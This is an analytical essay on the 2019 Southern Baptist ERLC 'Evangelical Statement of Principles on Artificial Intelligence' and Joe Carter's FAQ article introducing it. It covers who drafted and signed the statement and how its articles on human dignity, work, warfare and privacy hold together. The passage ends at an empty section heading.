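# Joe Carter and the 2019 Evangelical Statement of Principles on Artificial Intelligence

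## Who wrote the statement and how Joe Carter was connected to it

"Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" is a declaration of twelve short articles on how Christians should think about artificial intelligence (AI). The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) published it in Washington, D.C., on 11 April 2019, with the signatures of nearly seventy American evangelicals, Protestants who treat the Bible as the final authority on belief and conduct. Jason Thacker, a member of the commission's staff, led the drafting. Joe Carter, a journalist and editor who had also worked for the commission, introduced the statement the following week to readers of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network and publisher.

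The ERLC is the public-policy and ethics agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. In 2013 the ERLC said the Convention had more than 15.8 million members in over 46,000 churches; membership has since fallen to about 12.3 million. Each church governs itself, so the agency can publish and advocate but cannot commit a congregation to a view. Its trustees accepted this limit in 2013, when Baptist Press, the denomination's news service, reported that the agency still would not claim to represent all Southern Baptists.

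The ERLC, an agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, issued the statement, and individuals signed it. AI and Faith, a group that brings religious perspectives to the ethics of AI, was therefore not quite right to call it the first statement of AI "best practices" by a Christian denomination. The Convention's own resolution on AI came in 2023. *The Work of Our Hands*, a 2025 guide for churches by the ERLC's research team, reserves the phrase "first denominational statement" for that resolution.

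Each of the twelve articles has a paragraph beginning "We affirm" that says what the signers believe and a paragraph beginning "We deny" that says what they reject, followed by Bible references. This lets the signers support a use of AI and set limits on it in the same article. In the third article, for instance, they affirm the use of AI to inform moral decisions but deny that people can hand their moral responsibility over to it.

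The articles are based on the doctrine of the image of God. According to Genesis 1:26-28, God made human beings in his own image, and evangelicals conclude from this that every person has equal worth, regardless of ability. On this view, a machine that outperforms people at some task comes no closer to having a person's worth.

### Drafting and launch

The work took nine months, according to Carter in The Gospel Coalition's *The FAQs*, which would put its start in the summer of 2018. Thacker was then the ERLC's creative director and an associate research fellow. A biographical note in the Wheaton College Billy Graham Center's *AI, Ethics, and Preaching with Jason Thacker* gives his role as "project leader and lead drafter". He worked under Russell Moore, a theologian whom the ERLC's trustees had elected president in March 2013, as The Pathway (2021), a Missouri Baptist newspaper, recounts.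 Thacker confirms the arrangement in his own retrospective, AI and Faith's *Nine Months Later*, where he writes that he began the project under Moore's leadership. (The nine months in that title run forward from the launch and have nothing to do with the nine months of drafting.)

How much other people wrote is harder to establish. The ERLC said it had assembled experts in medicine, law, foreign policy, theology, ethics, business and technology "to draft" the principles. Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019) gives Thacker a larger role, saying he developed the text with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine. The title of lead drafter fits either account. Neither the agency nor the reporters who covered the launch published a list of the group's members.

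Tripp Parker, who led machine-learning work at Amazon, is the one outside adviser identified by name. He reviewed a late-stage draft and later signed the statement. According to AI and Faith, some of its members had been in touch with Thacker about a conference on faith and technology at Seattle Pacific University in December 2018. Thacker could not attend, but the emails continued and led to Parker's review.

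Dozens of people attended the launch event in Washington. Thacker moderated a panel of Moore, the national security expert Megan Riess, and Mark Tooley, president of the Institute on Religion and Democracy, who signed the statement. Taylor Barkley of the Charles Koch Institute, a libertarian organisation, also spoke. Strode (2019), in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, adds that the statement was a project of the ERLC's Research Institute.

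### Why they acted in 2019

Thacker gave his reasons in an essay that the ERLC published to introduce the statement. Carter quotes the essay and attributes it to Thacker. It opens with Google, whose employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to process drone video and identify potential targets. Google gave up the contract and issued its own principles for AI. Thacker took this episode and the later trouble over Google's ethics board as signs that the company had no settled ethic.

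Thacker then gave two reasons why Christians should take up the subject before they feel its effects. The first is that human dignity is at stake. He says much of the development of AI goes with a materialist view of the person as "a highly advanced organic computer". If that view is right, he argues, people are worth what they contribute economically, and some are worth more than others. The Christian answer is that people's worth comes from the status God gave them, not from their reasoning or any other ability.

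His second reason is the church's record. Thacker writes that on race, abortion and sexuality, Christians "sat on the sidelines and let others drive the conversation". With AI they had a chance to speak while the technology was still taking shape.

The appeal to dignity would justify a statement in any year, so the appeal to past silence explains the timing. Thacker also links AI development to materialism without naming a developer who holds materialist views, and his essay offers little to persuade readers who doubt the link.

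Moore made a better case for haste in a launch-day radio interview, WORLD's *Artificial intelligence and human dignity*. He said that warnings about a technology sound like science fiction before it becomes common, and that people stop thinking of it in moral terms once it is. If he is right, the time for useful moral argument is short. Teaching his sons to drive had also made him think that theirs was probably the last generation that would need to learn. He expected driverless vehicles to wipe out transport jobs "almost overnight", and thought churches would have to be ready to minister to the people who lost them. He told The Christian Post, in *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, that he feared others would fill the space if Christians left it empty.

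The ERLC was early for a church body, but not especially early in general. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) discussed the launch alongside an executive order on AI that President Trump issued in February and ethical guidelines that the European Commission published the week of the launch.

### The signatories

Counts of the first signers vary a little. Christianity Today gave about 65, Strode nearly 70, and Carter more than 60. A PDF copy of the statement lists 68 names. The ERLC gave over 70 in its 2025 guide, possibly because a few people signed after the launch or because it rounded loosely.

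Most of the signers were academics, pastors or heads of Christian organisations. A reader who sorted the names for a thread on the Peaceful Science forum, *The "Evangelical" Statement on AI*, counted 29 university staff (which must include seminary staff), 18 leaders of Christian organisations, 15 pastors and 7 people in the media. These add up to 69, one more than the PDF copy lists, but the proportions are sound.

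Southern Baptists were heavily represented among the signers. They included J. D. Greear, president of the Southern Baptist Convention, and Ronnie Floyd, who ran its Executive Committee. A dozen signers worked at Southern Baptist seminaries and six at the ERLC. Signers from other organizations included Jim Daly of the family ministry Focus on the Family, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, and Richard Mouw of Fuller Seminary. Christianity Today disclosed in its report that its editor in chief, Mark Galli, had also signed.

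Besides Parker, only two signers were listed with technology-related posts: John Dyer, who oversaw educational technology at Dallas Theological Seminary, and Albert Erisman, president of the Institute for Business, Technology, and Ethics. Another signer, Scott James, had a medical degree and was listed as a church elder. The signers thus had a much narrower range of expertise than the ERLC claimed for its drafting group, though the two groups may not have been the same.

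According to a note above the names, the signers' titles and institutions are listed only for identification and do not necessarily imply an institution's endorsement. Thacker wrote for AI and Faith that the drafters "were not claiming to speak for all evangelicals" and had deliberately kept the theological perspective narrow.

### Carter's posts and his relation to the statement

Carter joined the ERLC as director of communications in September 2013, three months after Moore took office. In the ERLC's announcement, Moore said he had "immediately sensed a kindred spirit" when he first read Carter's work. Baptist Press noted at the time that Carter was already an editor for The Gospel Coalition and a senior editor at the Acton Institute, a think tank that combines religious ethics with free-market economics.

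Later author biographies list the same three affiliations, but several, including the publisher Crossway's page *Joe Carter*, describe him as a "communications specialist" for the ERLC instead of its director of communications. None of these pages indicates when his title changed or how much of his time the job took.

Carter probably still held the ERLC post when the statement was launched in April 2019. *Joe Carter*, his author page at the Foundation for Economic Education, describes the job in the present tense above an article dated 26 February 2019. The Acton Institute did the same above several posts from July 2019.

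The evidence is weaker than it looks, because organisations often leave old biographies unchanged. Acton Institute's *Author Profile* has the same wording above posts from December 2016, so the July 2019 page may show only that nobody had revised the text. When Carter left Acton to become a pastor at McLean Bible Church in Virginia, his colleague John Couretas wrote a farewell, *Adieu and thank you, Joe Carter*, which puts the ERLC job in the past tense. It gives his last day as 6 September without a year, but The Org's *Joe Carter*, a staff-directory entry, dates the church post to September 2019. The past tense is weak evidence that Carter had left the ERLC by then, because Couretas also used it for the editing job at The Gospel Coalition, where Carter went on working. The Gospel Coalition's *Joe Carter*, a later author page, lists him as a senior writer and no longer mentions the ERLC.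 He therefore left the agency at some point, but the dates support only that he had probably not left when the statement appeared.

If that is correct, Carter was writing about a document from his own employer. Moore also connected the two organisations, since he led the ERLC and sat on The Gospel Coalition's Council. Carter gives both of Moore's positions in the body of his Gospel Coalition article but does not mention any post of his own at the ERLC.

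Nothing in the record shows that Carter helped write the statement. Thacker does not mention him in his account of the project, and neither do the reporters who covered the launch. In his own article, Carter credits the work to the ERLC and says Thacker headed it. As a communications specialist, Carter might well have helped publicise the launch, but that is a guess based on his job title.

Carter's name is also missing from the 68 in the PDF copy. The ERLC gives a higher count, so a few people may have signed after that copy was made, but there is no sign that Carter was one of them. His absence is weak evidence of reluctance or disagreement. Of the five people whose appointments the ERLC announced together in September 2013, Daniel Darling and Trillia Newbell signed the statement. Carter did not, and neither did Phillip Bethancourt or Daniel Patterson, who both served Moore as executive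 vice president.

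## What the statement says about the image of God, work, war and privacy

The first three of the statement's twelve articles cover the image of God, the nature of technology and how AI relates to human beings. The next eight cover medicine, bias, sexuality, work, privacy, security, war and public policy, and the last covers the future of AI. In a preamble, the signers declare the Bible free of error and tell Christians not to fear any technological development, because God is sovereign over history. Much of the text in the articles is general theology. The signers come closer to practical guidance on work, war and privacy, where they draw their reasons from the first article, on the image of God.

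### Worth and responsibility

In Article 1, the signers affirm that every person, made in God's image, has "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency" and is distinct from everything else God made. Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly and to answer for it. The signers deny that anyone should use technology to usurp the "dominion and stewardship" that God gave to humanity alone, meaning the task in Genesis of ruling and caring for the rest of creation. They also deny that anyone should assign a machine human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency.

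A signer therefore cannot rank people by intelligence or usefulness, or support rights for a machine on the ground that it has a person's standing. A signer might be able to support a purely technical legal status for machines, like that of a company, but the signers do not discuss this.

In Article 3, the signers accept AI as an aid to moral judgement because it handles data well and often exceeds human ability, but they deny that humans "can or should" cede their responsibility to any AI, present or future. If people cannot cede responsibility, a hospital that blames its software for a death is mistaken about who is to blame. Denying that they "should" adds that it is wrong even to try.

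The signers reason that moral agency sets human beings apart from the rest of creation, so machines lack it. Since only a moral agent can bear responsibility, people must be responsible when a machine does harm. This conclusion needs another premise, because harm can also occur with nobody to blame, as when lightning kills a walker. The signers supply one by saying that God will judge humanity for its own actions and for those of "the tools we create". Readers who do not expect a divine judgment would need some other reason to think that a person is always responsible for what a machine does.

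In the Wall Street Journal, the immunologist Joshua Swamidass applied this article of the statement to driverless cars. A car facing a collision may have to either swerve, endangering its passengers, or hit a pedestrian. Swamidass thought the signers seemed to oppose leaving such a choice to software, though he found the text unclear, and he warned of needless bans on technology that saves lives. Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019). On his reading, the programmers of a driverless car have made the moral decision ahead of time and remain responsible for it, even if they let a mass of data settle the car's behaviour.

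Bartlett's reading fits the wording better. The signers forbid people to hand over accountability, and a carmaker can automate steering without doing that. But he also grants that current practice often leaves the chain of responsibility unclear, especially for consumers. Article 3 commits a signer to the view that some person is to blame for a fatal swerve, but leaves open whether that person is the programmer, the manufacturer or the owner who switched the system on.

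Article 12 extends the claim to future AI. The signers expect AI that "will far surpass many human abilities" but deny that it will "ever obtain a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value" to human beings. The denial is unconditional, so even if a machine outdid people at science, conversation and moral advice, a signer would still have to deny that it was equal to them in worth.

### Ability or status?

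Whether that position is coherent depends on what gives people their worth. If worth comes from an ability such as reasoning, a machine with the same ability would have a claim to equal worth, and Article 12 would be a prediction that engineers will never build one. If worth is a status that God confers, nothing engineers build could affect it.

In his launch essay for the ERLC, Thacker described the image of God as a status. But he wrote of "the status and role that God gave humanity in creation", and "role" makes this slightly less clear, because a role is something a person carries out, and a newborn carries out very little.

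Article 1 has a similar difficulty. It lists moral agency with worth and dignity as something God gave to "each human being". But moral agency in the ordinary sense is an ability, and infants and people with advanced dementia have little or none. The signers would hardly say that such people are worth less, so they must mean either that moral agency belongs to human beings as a kind, whatever an individual can do, or that worth does not depend on it.

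Five years later, Thacker (2024) gave a more careful answer in *Defining Humanity Down*. He sorts traditional accounts of the image of God into three groups. Some theologians find the image in reason or another mental power, some in the capacity for relationships with God and other people, and some in the work of ruling creation as God's representatives. He thinks all three describe real consequences of the image, but he rejects them as definitions because each would leave out human beings who lack the power in question, including some disabled people, young children and the unborn. He proposes instead an "ontological status", a standing that a person has simply by being a biological human being made in God's image. He draws support from the Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann, who holds that membership of the human species is the only test of who is a person.

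In this account, moral responsibility goes with the task of ruling creation, so it follows from being made in God's image and is not part of the basis for human worth. That removes the difficulty in Article 1. The ERLC still took this view in its 2025 guide for churches, which roots dignity in "what God says about us" rather than in performance, usefulness or "mere capacities".

On this reading Articles 1 and 12 are consistent, and the argument protects severely disabled people while excluding machines, however clever. But someone who does not already believe that God conferred the status has no independent reason to accept the argument. Thacker anticipates this objection and answers with C. S. Lewis's remark that people cannot go on "seeing through" things forever. Lewis may be right that explanation has to stop somewhere, but a secular philosopher could quote the same line to justify stopping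 at consciousness or the ability to suffer.

Article 3 is less well supported than the other two. Treating human worth as a status can explain why a machine doesn't have it. But the signers' claim that technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity" for moral agency is about a capacity, and they don't explain what a machine would have to lack or why it must always lack it. Thacker begins to give an explanation in his 2024 article, where he argues that machines do not know or understand what they are doing. He also calls human-level AI "likely not even possible" because people are spiritual as well as material beings. If worth is a status, he doesn't need that prediction and can concede any level of machine ability, as the signers very nearly did in Article 12.

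### Work

Article 7 starts from the belief that work is part of God's plan for human beings. The verses listed under it include Genesis 2:15, in which God puts the first man in a garden to tend it. This happens before the first sin, so work cannot be merely a punishment. The signers do not limit work to "commercial activity" but also count the many ways people serve each other. By this definition, a woman who leaves a paid job to nurse her father is still working.

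In Article 7, the signatories accept that AI can aid people's work and expect some people to lose their jobs. They say the church has a responsibility to help care for those people and to encourage employers and governments to invest in "the development of human beings". Religion News Service summarised Article 7 as saying that technology should enhance work and not replace it, which goes further than the text, because the article does not forbid employers to automate jobs.

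In the denial, the signers reject the idea that economic contribution alone determines a person's worth, which applies Article 1 to the unemployed. They also say that humanity should not use AI as a reason to move toward "lives of pure leisure", even if greater wealth makes such lives possible. The two claims are consistent because worth is separate from purpose. A man who never works again loses none of his worth, but in the signers' view he has given up something God made him to do. A signer could still support a state income for everyone, provided that the people who received it kept serving others in some way, but could not endorse the hope that machines will one day free humanity from work altogether.

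Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor and founder of the group CoCreatorsTech, welcomed the statement overall but told The Christian Post in April 2019 that it was short-sighted about automation. Citing the McKinsey Global Institute, he forecast that automation would raise US unemployment to 11–22% by 2030; he put the rate in the Great Depression at 25%. He added that 57% of American churches had fewer than 100 members and that many of these could barely pay a pastor. He argued that even an 11% fall in giving could halve the number of churches in a decade.

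So far the forecast looks much too high. Unemployment stood at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Benek may also have misread his source, mistaking an estimate of workers who would have to change jobs for an estimate of workers who would have none. The key finding of the McKinsey Global Institute's *Retraining and reskilling workers in the age of automation*, a summary of the institute's work, is that there may be enough work for full employment to 2030 "under most scenarios", though the transitions between occupations would be very hard.

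His worry is still current, however. Lichtenberg (2025), in *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*, reported an estimate by the same institute that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of unemployment of 10 to 20% within one to five years (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, 2025). That is close to Benek's range, and Amodei's period also runs to 2030.

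Benek's criticism of Article 7 is partly unfair. The drafters did foresee lost jobs and gave churches a duty to the people who lose them. But they did not consider that the same layoffs would cut the churches' income, leaving congregations with more people to help and less money to do it with. Benek does not show how he calculated that an 11% fall in giving would close half of the churches, and that seems like a lot of closures for a modest loss, but his general point does not depend on the figure. Thacker later told AI and Faith that the drafters had kept the document concise and wanted it to be timeless. That would explain the absence of numbers, but not why the drafters created a duty that falls mainly on churches without considering how they would pay for it.

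### War

In Article 10, the signers affirm that love of neighbour and the principles of just war should govern AI in warfare. Those principles are Christian and philosophical tests of when and how people may fight a war, and they include the protection of non-combatants. The signers say AI may reduce loss of life and better protect non-combatants. They deny that anyone can delegate "human agency or moral culpability in war" to a machine, and that any nation or group has the right to use AI for genocide, terrorism, torture or other war crimes.

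Thacker had traced the approach in Christianity Today in 2018 to Augustine of Hippo's reading of Romans 13:4, a verse on the ruler's authority to punish wrongdoers. He thought that more accurate targeting could spare innocent people, but noted that just war thinkers forbid indiscriminate force, meaning weapons that nobody can control or contain, such as the nuclear bomb. He also worried that soldiers who see their enemies only as blips on a screen may forget that those enemies are people. The verses under Article 10 include Matthew 5:44, the command to love one's enemies.

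Article 10 states that any lethal action that AI conducts or "substantially" enables "must employ human oversight or review". Signing it does not commit anyone to pacifism, or even to opposing autonomous weapons as such. The article asks for less than a July 2018 pledge by some 2,400 AI researchers to block the development of fully autonomous weapons.

Oversight and review differ in timing. Oversight suggests that a person watches the system while it works and can stop it. Review can mean checking a target beforehand or studying the record afterwards. Because the statement joins the words with "or", either one is enough. An army could let a weapon choose its target and fire, have an officer examine the video the next morning, and satisfy the sentence as written. The officer's report might lead to a punishment or a software repair, but it could not help a farmer whom the weapon had mistaken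 for a fighter.

Other parts of the article restrict military AI but don't require a person to approve individual strikes beforehand. Under the article, human agents bear "full moral responsibility" for whatever a deployed system does, and legitimate authorities must continually review the data and decision-making processes behind military AI. A commander who released an unreliable weapon would therefore be guilty of the result, and the rule protecting non-combatants would forbid releasing it.

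Project Maven, the drone-video contract that Google gave up in 2018, shows how the article works in practice. Its software passed potential targets to military and civilian analysts. Thacker described military decisions using four stages devised by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel: observe, orient, decide and act. Maven automated much of the observing and some of the orienting, while people still decided and acted.

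Suppose an analyst sees a truck that Maven has flagged, studies the footage, and passes it to a commander who orders a strike. AI has arguably "substantially enabled" the killing, so the statement requires human oversight or review, which the analyst and commander have provided. Maven then satisfies the statement as long as the Defense Department keeps examining its data and errors and the commander is answerable for a wrong target. A signer could admire the Google employees who protested and still think the company was wrong to withdraw. Thacker held roughly this view. He saw in the protest a reflection of the dignity God gives to all people, and concluded that Christians should support developing such tools to defend the oppressed.

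The result is less clear if the military speeds the system up. An analyst who approves hundreds of flagged vehicles an hour nominally oversees the system, and the statement sets no minimum time or amount of information for each approval. If software then makes the decision and carries out the strike, and officers check afterwards, the permission for "review" covers the case. The denial that human agency can be delegated seems to count against this. But the denial may mean only that people remain responsible whatever the machine does, as in Article 3, and on that reading the strike is still permissible.

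Thacker had cited a Defense Department directive as keeping a human in the loop "at least for the time being", but doubted that this arrangement would last if other countries fielded faster weapons. Article 10's wording would still apply after such a change, which makes it more durable but also weaker. The ERLC issued an explainer with a highlight from each article but omitted Article 10's sentence on oversight or review, so people who read only the explainer would not have seen the problem.

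The agency has not withdrawn the wording. Foley (2025), in *ERLC warns against use of artificial intelligence to write sermons*, reported the September 2025 release of the agency's guide for churches, which includes the 2019 statement as an appendix. In the guide's foreword, RaShan Frost, the ERLC's director of research, lists warfare among the things AI has changed and presents the statement as groundwork to build on.

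### Privacy and surveillance

In Article 8 the signers call privacy and personal property "intertwined individual rights and choices" that governments, corporations and other groups should not violate, "even in the pursuit of the common good". They add that God knows everything about a person, but that nobody has a duty to be as open with society.

In the denial, the signers call informed consent "requisite" but reject the idea that it is the only standard a data collector has to meet. A company thus needs its customers' agreement and still has to show that it does not manipulate or demean them. The signers apply this to data "individually or in the aggregate", which is useful because a man may agree to share his location with one app and his purchases with another without knowing what someone could learn about his health by combining them. They also oppose the use of "generative applications"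 to distort truth, an early warning about fabricated images and text. At the launch, Christianity Today called the article "particularly prescient" in light of the arguments over social media.

The article's claims that consent is necessary and that it is not enough rest on different ideas. The verses listed under the article include Exodus 20:15, "You shall not steal", which fits the pairing of privacy with property, since taking someone's data without asking is a kind of theft. That explains why consent is necessary but not why it falls short, because an owner who gives something away has not been robbed. The signers appeal to love of neighbour for the second claim, because a loving neighbour does not exploit a person's weakness merely because the person clicked "accept".

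Article 9, on security, is hard to reconcile with this. The signers affirm that AI has "legitimate applications in policing, intelligence, surveillance, investigation" where these support the government's duty to protect life, respect human rights and pursue justice. They deny that it should dehumanise or harm people, and condemn its use to suppress free expression and other basic rights. But the police usually watch suspects without asking for their consent, and they do so for public safety, which is part of the common good.

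A signer could reconcile the articles by saying that only unjust intrusion violates privacy, so a lawful search does not. But the phrase about the common good would then restrict governments little, because any government can describe its surveillance as lawful and just. The signers need a test that separates proper surveillance from improper, such as a court's warrant, a limit on how long the police may keep the data, or a rule that the intrusion must be in proportion to the crime. Article 9 contains none of these, and it lacks even the continual review by legitimate authorities that Article 10 requires for military systems.

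In the week the statement was launched, Thacker wrote in Christianity Today that Chinese officials were using facial recognition and DNA samples to control the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Human rights groups said at the time that the state had detained more than a million of them. Such a programme clearly violates Article 9, because it serves to suppress a people's faith. Thacker also observed that China deployed its cameras "under the banner of national security", so a stated purpose of security cannot be enough to make surveillance legitimate.

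The statement is harder to apply when a city in a democracy runs facial recognition on its street cameras to find a murder suspect, scanning thousands of passers-by who have not consented. Article 8 requires their consent, but Article 9 treats the search as a legitimate use of AI in an investigation, so a signer could cite the statement for or against it. The theological framework in the ERLC's 2025 guide does not address this conflict, since none of its six principles deals with privacy or surveillance.

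## How Carter presented the statement to his readers

Carter's article, "The FAQs: What Christians Should Know About Artificial Intelligence", appeared on The Gospel Coalition's website the week after the launch. It consists of eight questions with short answers. Only the first and last answers mention the statement. The other six introduce AI to beginners, explaining, for example, roughly how a computer learns to recognise a face. Carter does not explain what any of the statement's twelve articles says.

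### The eight questions

Under "What just happened?" Carter reports that the statement was released to give the church an ethical framework for thinking about AI. He then quotes Moore, who says that no issues keep him awake at night like technology and AI, and that the church must insist on uses of AI that respect people's dignity as creatures made in God's image.

Carter takes his definition of AI from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term. McCarthy defined it as getting a computer to do things that people would call intelligent if a person did them. Carter adds that there is no standard definition because people don't agree on what intelligence is. He divides AI into narrow and general. Narrow AI performs a limited range of intellectual tasks and does not understand context. General AI could perform "many or all" of the intellectual tasks a human can do, and could judge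 by context. Carter says nobody knows whether general AI is possible. He thinks that if someone did build it, it would probably lack sentience, the ability to perceive its surroundings and to feel such things as pain and pleasure.

Carter's answer on machine learning is less careful. He writes that a machine must be able to "learn" to count as AI, and then that not all AI involves machine learning. The second claim is sounder, since many early AI systems followed rules that people wrote by hand. He describes learning in two stages. In training, programmers feed the machine thousands or millions of pictures of faces, and it generalises from them. In inference, it draws conclusions from what it has learned. Carter says programmers teach the machine to expect certain properties of a face, such as the average distance between nose and eyes. That describes older software better than the neural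 networks of 2019, which learned useful patterns from the training data.

Carter's examples of good uses begin with voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which he says only save most people time but could give disabled people more independence. He also expects AI to speed up MRI scans, so that patients would spend less time in the machine and hospitals could scan more people each day. Cheaper, faster scans would also let doctors order an MRI in place of an X-ray or CT scan and spare the patient the radiation. Carter describes these benefits without theology, but in Article 4 of the statement the signers call such medical advances expressions of "God's common grace", the kindness God shows to believers and unbelievers alike. They also deny that anything apart from Jesus Christ can finally end death and disease.

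Carter's first example of a bad use comes from China. He quotes a New York Times report that the Chinese government wants to identify and track 1.4 billion people with facial recognition and other AI. His second is a Facebook system that let advertisers restrict who saw their ads by race, religion and national origin. The U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development had just sued the company over it. Carter does not connect the case to Article 5, on bias, which it would have illustrated. As he describes the case, advertisers did the excluding, so it fits the signers' denial that anyone should use AI to violate human dignity better than their warning that AI is "inherently subject to bias".

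After a long answer on moral concerns, Carter advises Christians to make the most of AI's benefits, take the lead on "the question of machine morality" and help limit the dangers. He ends by citing Thacker, who says that companies and governments are not the ultimate authority on human dignity and that Christians should take their framework from the Bible's command to love God and neighbour. Neither Carter nor Thacker says what a pastor or a Christian engineer should do next.

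### Explaining, endorsing and defending

Carter explains AI at some length but says little about the statement beyond who produced it and what it is for, and he quotes none of its twelve articles. He endorses its purpose, saying in his own voice that Christians need to be prepared for AI. He does not defend the statement, as he argues for none of the articles and mentions no objections.

Carter tells his readers little of the signers' reasoning. He mentions the image of God, on which the statement bases its claims about worth, work and war, only when he quotes Moore. He discusses privacy only through the examples of China and Facebook, and says nothing about consent. He does not mention work or war.

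His other writing does not fill the gap on work. In *Automation and the future of work and welfare*, a post for the Acton Institute, Carter asks whether automation will leave enough work for people and how losing it would affect "our humanity and flourishing". The post only introduces a 2018 conference talk by Victor Claar, a scholar affiliated with the institute, and Carter does not answer the questions himself.

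Carter left out the articles, although the question-and-answer format had room for them. The ERLC's own explainer, written within days of the launch, uses the same format and includes highlights from the articles. It also shares whole sentences with Carter's piece, including its account of machine learning. The explainer names no author, so the overlap shows only that one text drew on the other or that both drew on a third. In their place, Carter discussed good and bad uses of AI and covered machine ethics more fully, perhaps because he thought readers had to understand the technology first.

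A more important difference concerns self-driving cars. Both texts raise the question of whether a car should always minimise deaths or put its passengers first. The explainer then says that humans must decide such questions, which is close to the point of Article 3. Carter moves on to sex robots without further comment.

### The four kinds of ethical agent

Carter's answer on moral concerns starts from the idea that machines which mimic human intelligence may be engaging in moral behaviour, and would then be "artificial moral agents". He takes a list of four kinds from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. (He spells the name "Moore", which invites confusion with Russell Moore, whom he has already quoted.)

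The list includes simpler machines than Carter's introduction suggests. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor defines an ethical impact agent as anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time, even though it does not mimic human intelligence. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, checks the customer's balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Moor's standard example is a normal adult human being.

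Carter describes each kind of agent in one line, and his line on explicit agents leaves out what distinguishes them. He calls them machines with "algorithms to act ethically", but a cash machine also runs on algorithms. For Moor, explicit agents act from ethical principles rather than merely conforming to them. Moor's model is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. Moor is also willing to assume that no algorithm could tell anyone exactly what to do in every situation, and says that people act ethically without one.

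Carter says the real concern is whether machines are implicit or explicit agents, and that the line is often hard to draw. Moor (2007) supports the second point in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, where he writes that the difference may sometimes be "only a matter of degree". A self-driving car that brakes for every obstacle is an implicit agent, while one that weighed its passengers' safety against a pedestrian's, and adjusted its principles to the case, would be closer to an explicit agent.

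Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes today's autonomous vehicles as implicit agents because engineers have programmed their moral behaviour as safety constraints. He also raises a difficulty for the rule that a car should always minimise deaths. Finding the least harmful outcome of a collision may belong to a class of problems for which no known exact method stays fast as the problem grows, and the car has only milliseconds. Programmers would then have to settle for an approximation, even if everyone accepted the rule.

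### Could a signer accept Carter's list?

Carter writes that few machines will ever become full ethical agents, "if it's even possible". In Article 3 of the statement, the signers say that technology cannot have the capacity for moral agency at all.

There is no real conflict between the signers' view and Moor's first three kinds of agent. A cash machine can be an implicit ethical agent without being a moral agent in the signers' sense, since it isn't accountable for what it does. The same is arguably true of an explicit agent. Moor argues that a machine might make good ethical decisions without consciousness or free will, just as a chess program plays well without them. He says that machines without full agency would have no rights, and that people could hold them "causally responsible" for a mistake and repair them. A signer could say the same about faulty brakes. Moor also suggests that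 robots might distribute disaster aid more fairly than the people who mishandled relief after Hurricane Katrina. A signer could agree, as long as a person remained accountable for the result.

Carter defines full ethical agents, by contrast, as machines that are ethical "in the same way humans are". In Article 3, the signers deny that such a machine can exist. Carter doubts that one can exist but leaves the question open, while anyone who accepts the denial has to regard it as closed.

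Carter's sentence can be reconciled with Article 3 if he was only reporting how specialists see the matter. That is a fair reading, since he introduces the list as coming "from a machine ethics perspective", and the specialists are divided. As Czyszczoń recounts, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view implies that the right mental processes would be enough for moral agency, while David Chalmers's implies that there is no true moral responsibility without conscious experience. Nothing in Carter's article suggests that he rejected Article 3, but he never tells his readers that the statement takes a side on this question.

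Carter also introduced the statement with an awkward term, "artificial moral agent", though the ERLC's explainer uses it too. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose criticism Czyszczoń also reports, warns that treating machines as agents lets designers shift blame from themselves to the algorithm. The signers had the same worry about people handing over their responsibility.

### Neutrality and sex robots

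Carter and the signers agree more clearly about whether AI is neutral. In Article 2, the signers deny that "the use of AI is morally neutral". Carter writes that most AI machines will be ethical impact agents because their influence is unlikely to be "ethically neutral".

The signers were speaking about the use of AI, but Religion News Service dropped the word "use" and reported their view as being that AI itself is not neutral. Carter's claim is broader than theirs because an impact agent can start doing harm without any change in how people use it. One of Moor's examples is a program that stores years as two digits, which compared dates correctly until 2000 and incorrectly afterwards.

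In Article 6, the signers affirm the goodness of God's design for human sexuality and deny that the pursuit of sexual pleasure justifies developing or using AI. Christianity Today noted that this was one of the few places where the largely conceptual document condemns a particular use. Carter had already written about the subject in "The FAQs: Christians and the Moral Threat of Sex Robots" in 2018, and he reworked a sentence from that piece for his 2019 article.

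Christian Today's *Sex robots are becoming a thing* quotes two passages of the earlier piece. In one, Carter cited a survey in which 24% of men and 9% of women said they would consider sex with a robot, and almost half of Americans expected it to become common within 50 years. He concluded that churches and families "need to begin preparing today". But in his retrospective nine months after the launch, Thacker listed sexuality among the topics that were "not pressing yet" and said the drafters had included it so that Christians would have categories ready when they needed them.

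Carter and the signers also give different reasons. Carter argued in 2019 that sex robots could reduce men's empathy by teaching them to treat women, and sometimes children, as objects. Christian Today cites a similar argument from Kathleen Richardson, a feminist academic, that the robots encourage men to see women as property. Christian Today's own objections are theological. It argues that sex with a robot departs from God's design for marriage because it serves only love of self and can never lead to children.

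Article 6 also rests on that design, and it would hold even if sex robots harmed nobody else. Carter's argument is more likely to persuade readers who are not Christians, but it depends on a claim about men's behaviour that he gives no evidence for in the article. If researchers found no loss of empathy, he would have to rely on the signers' reason instead.

### General AI after 2019

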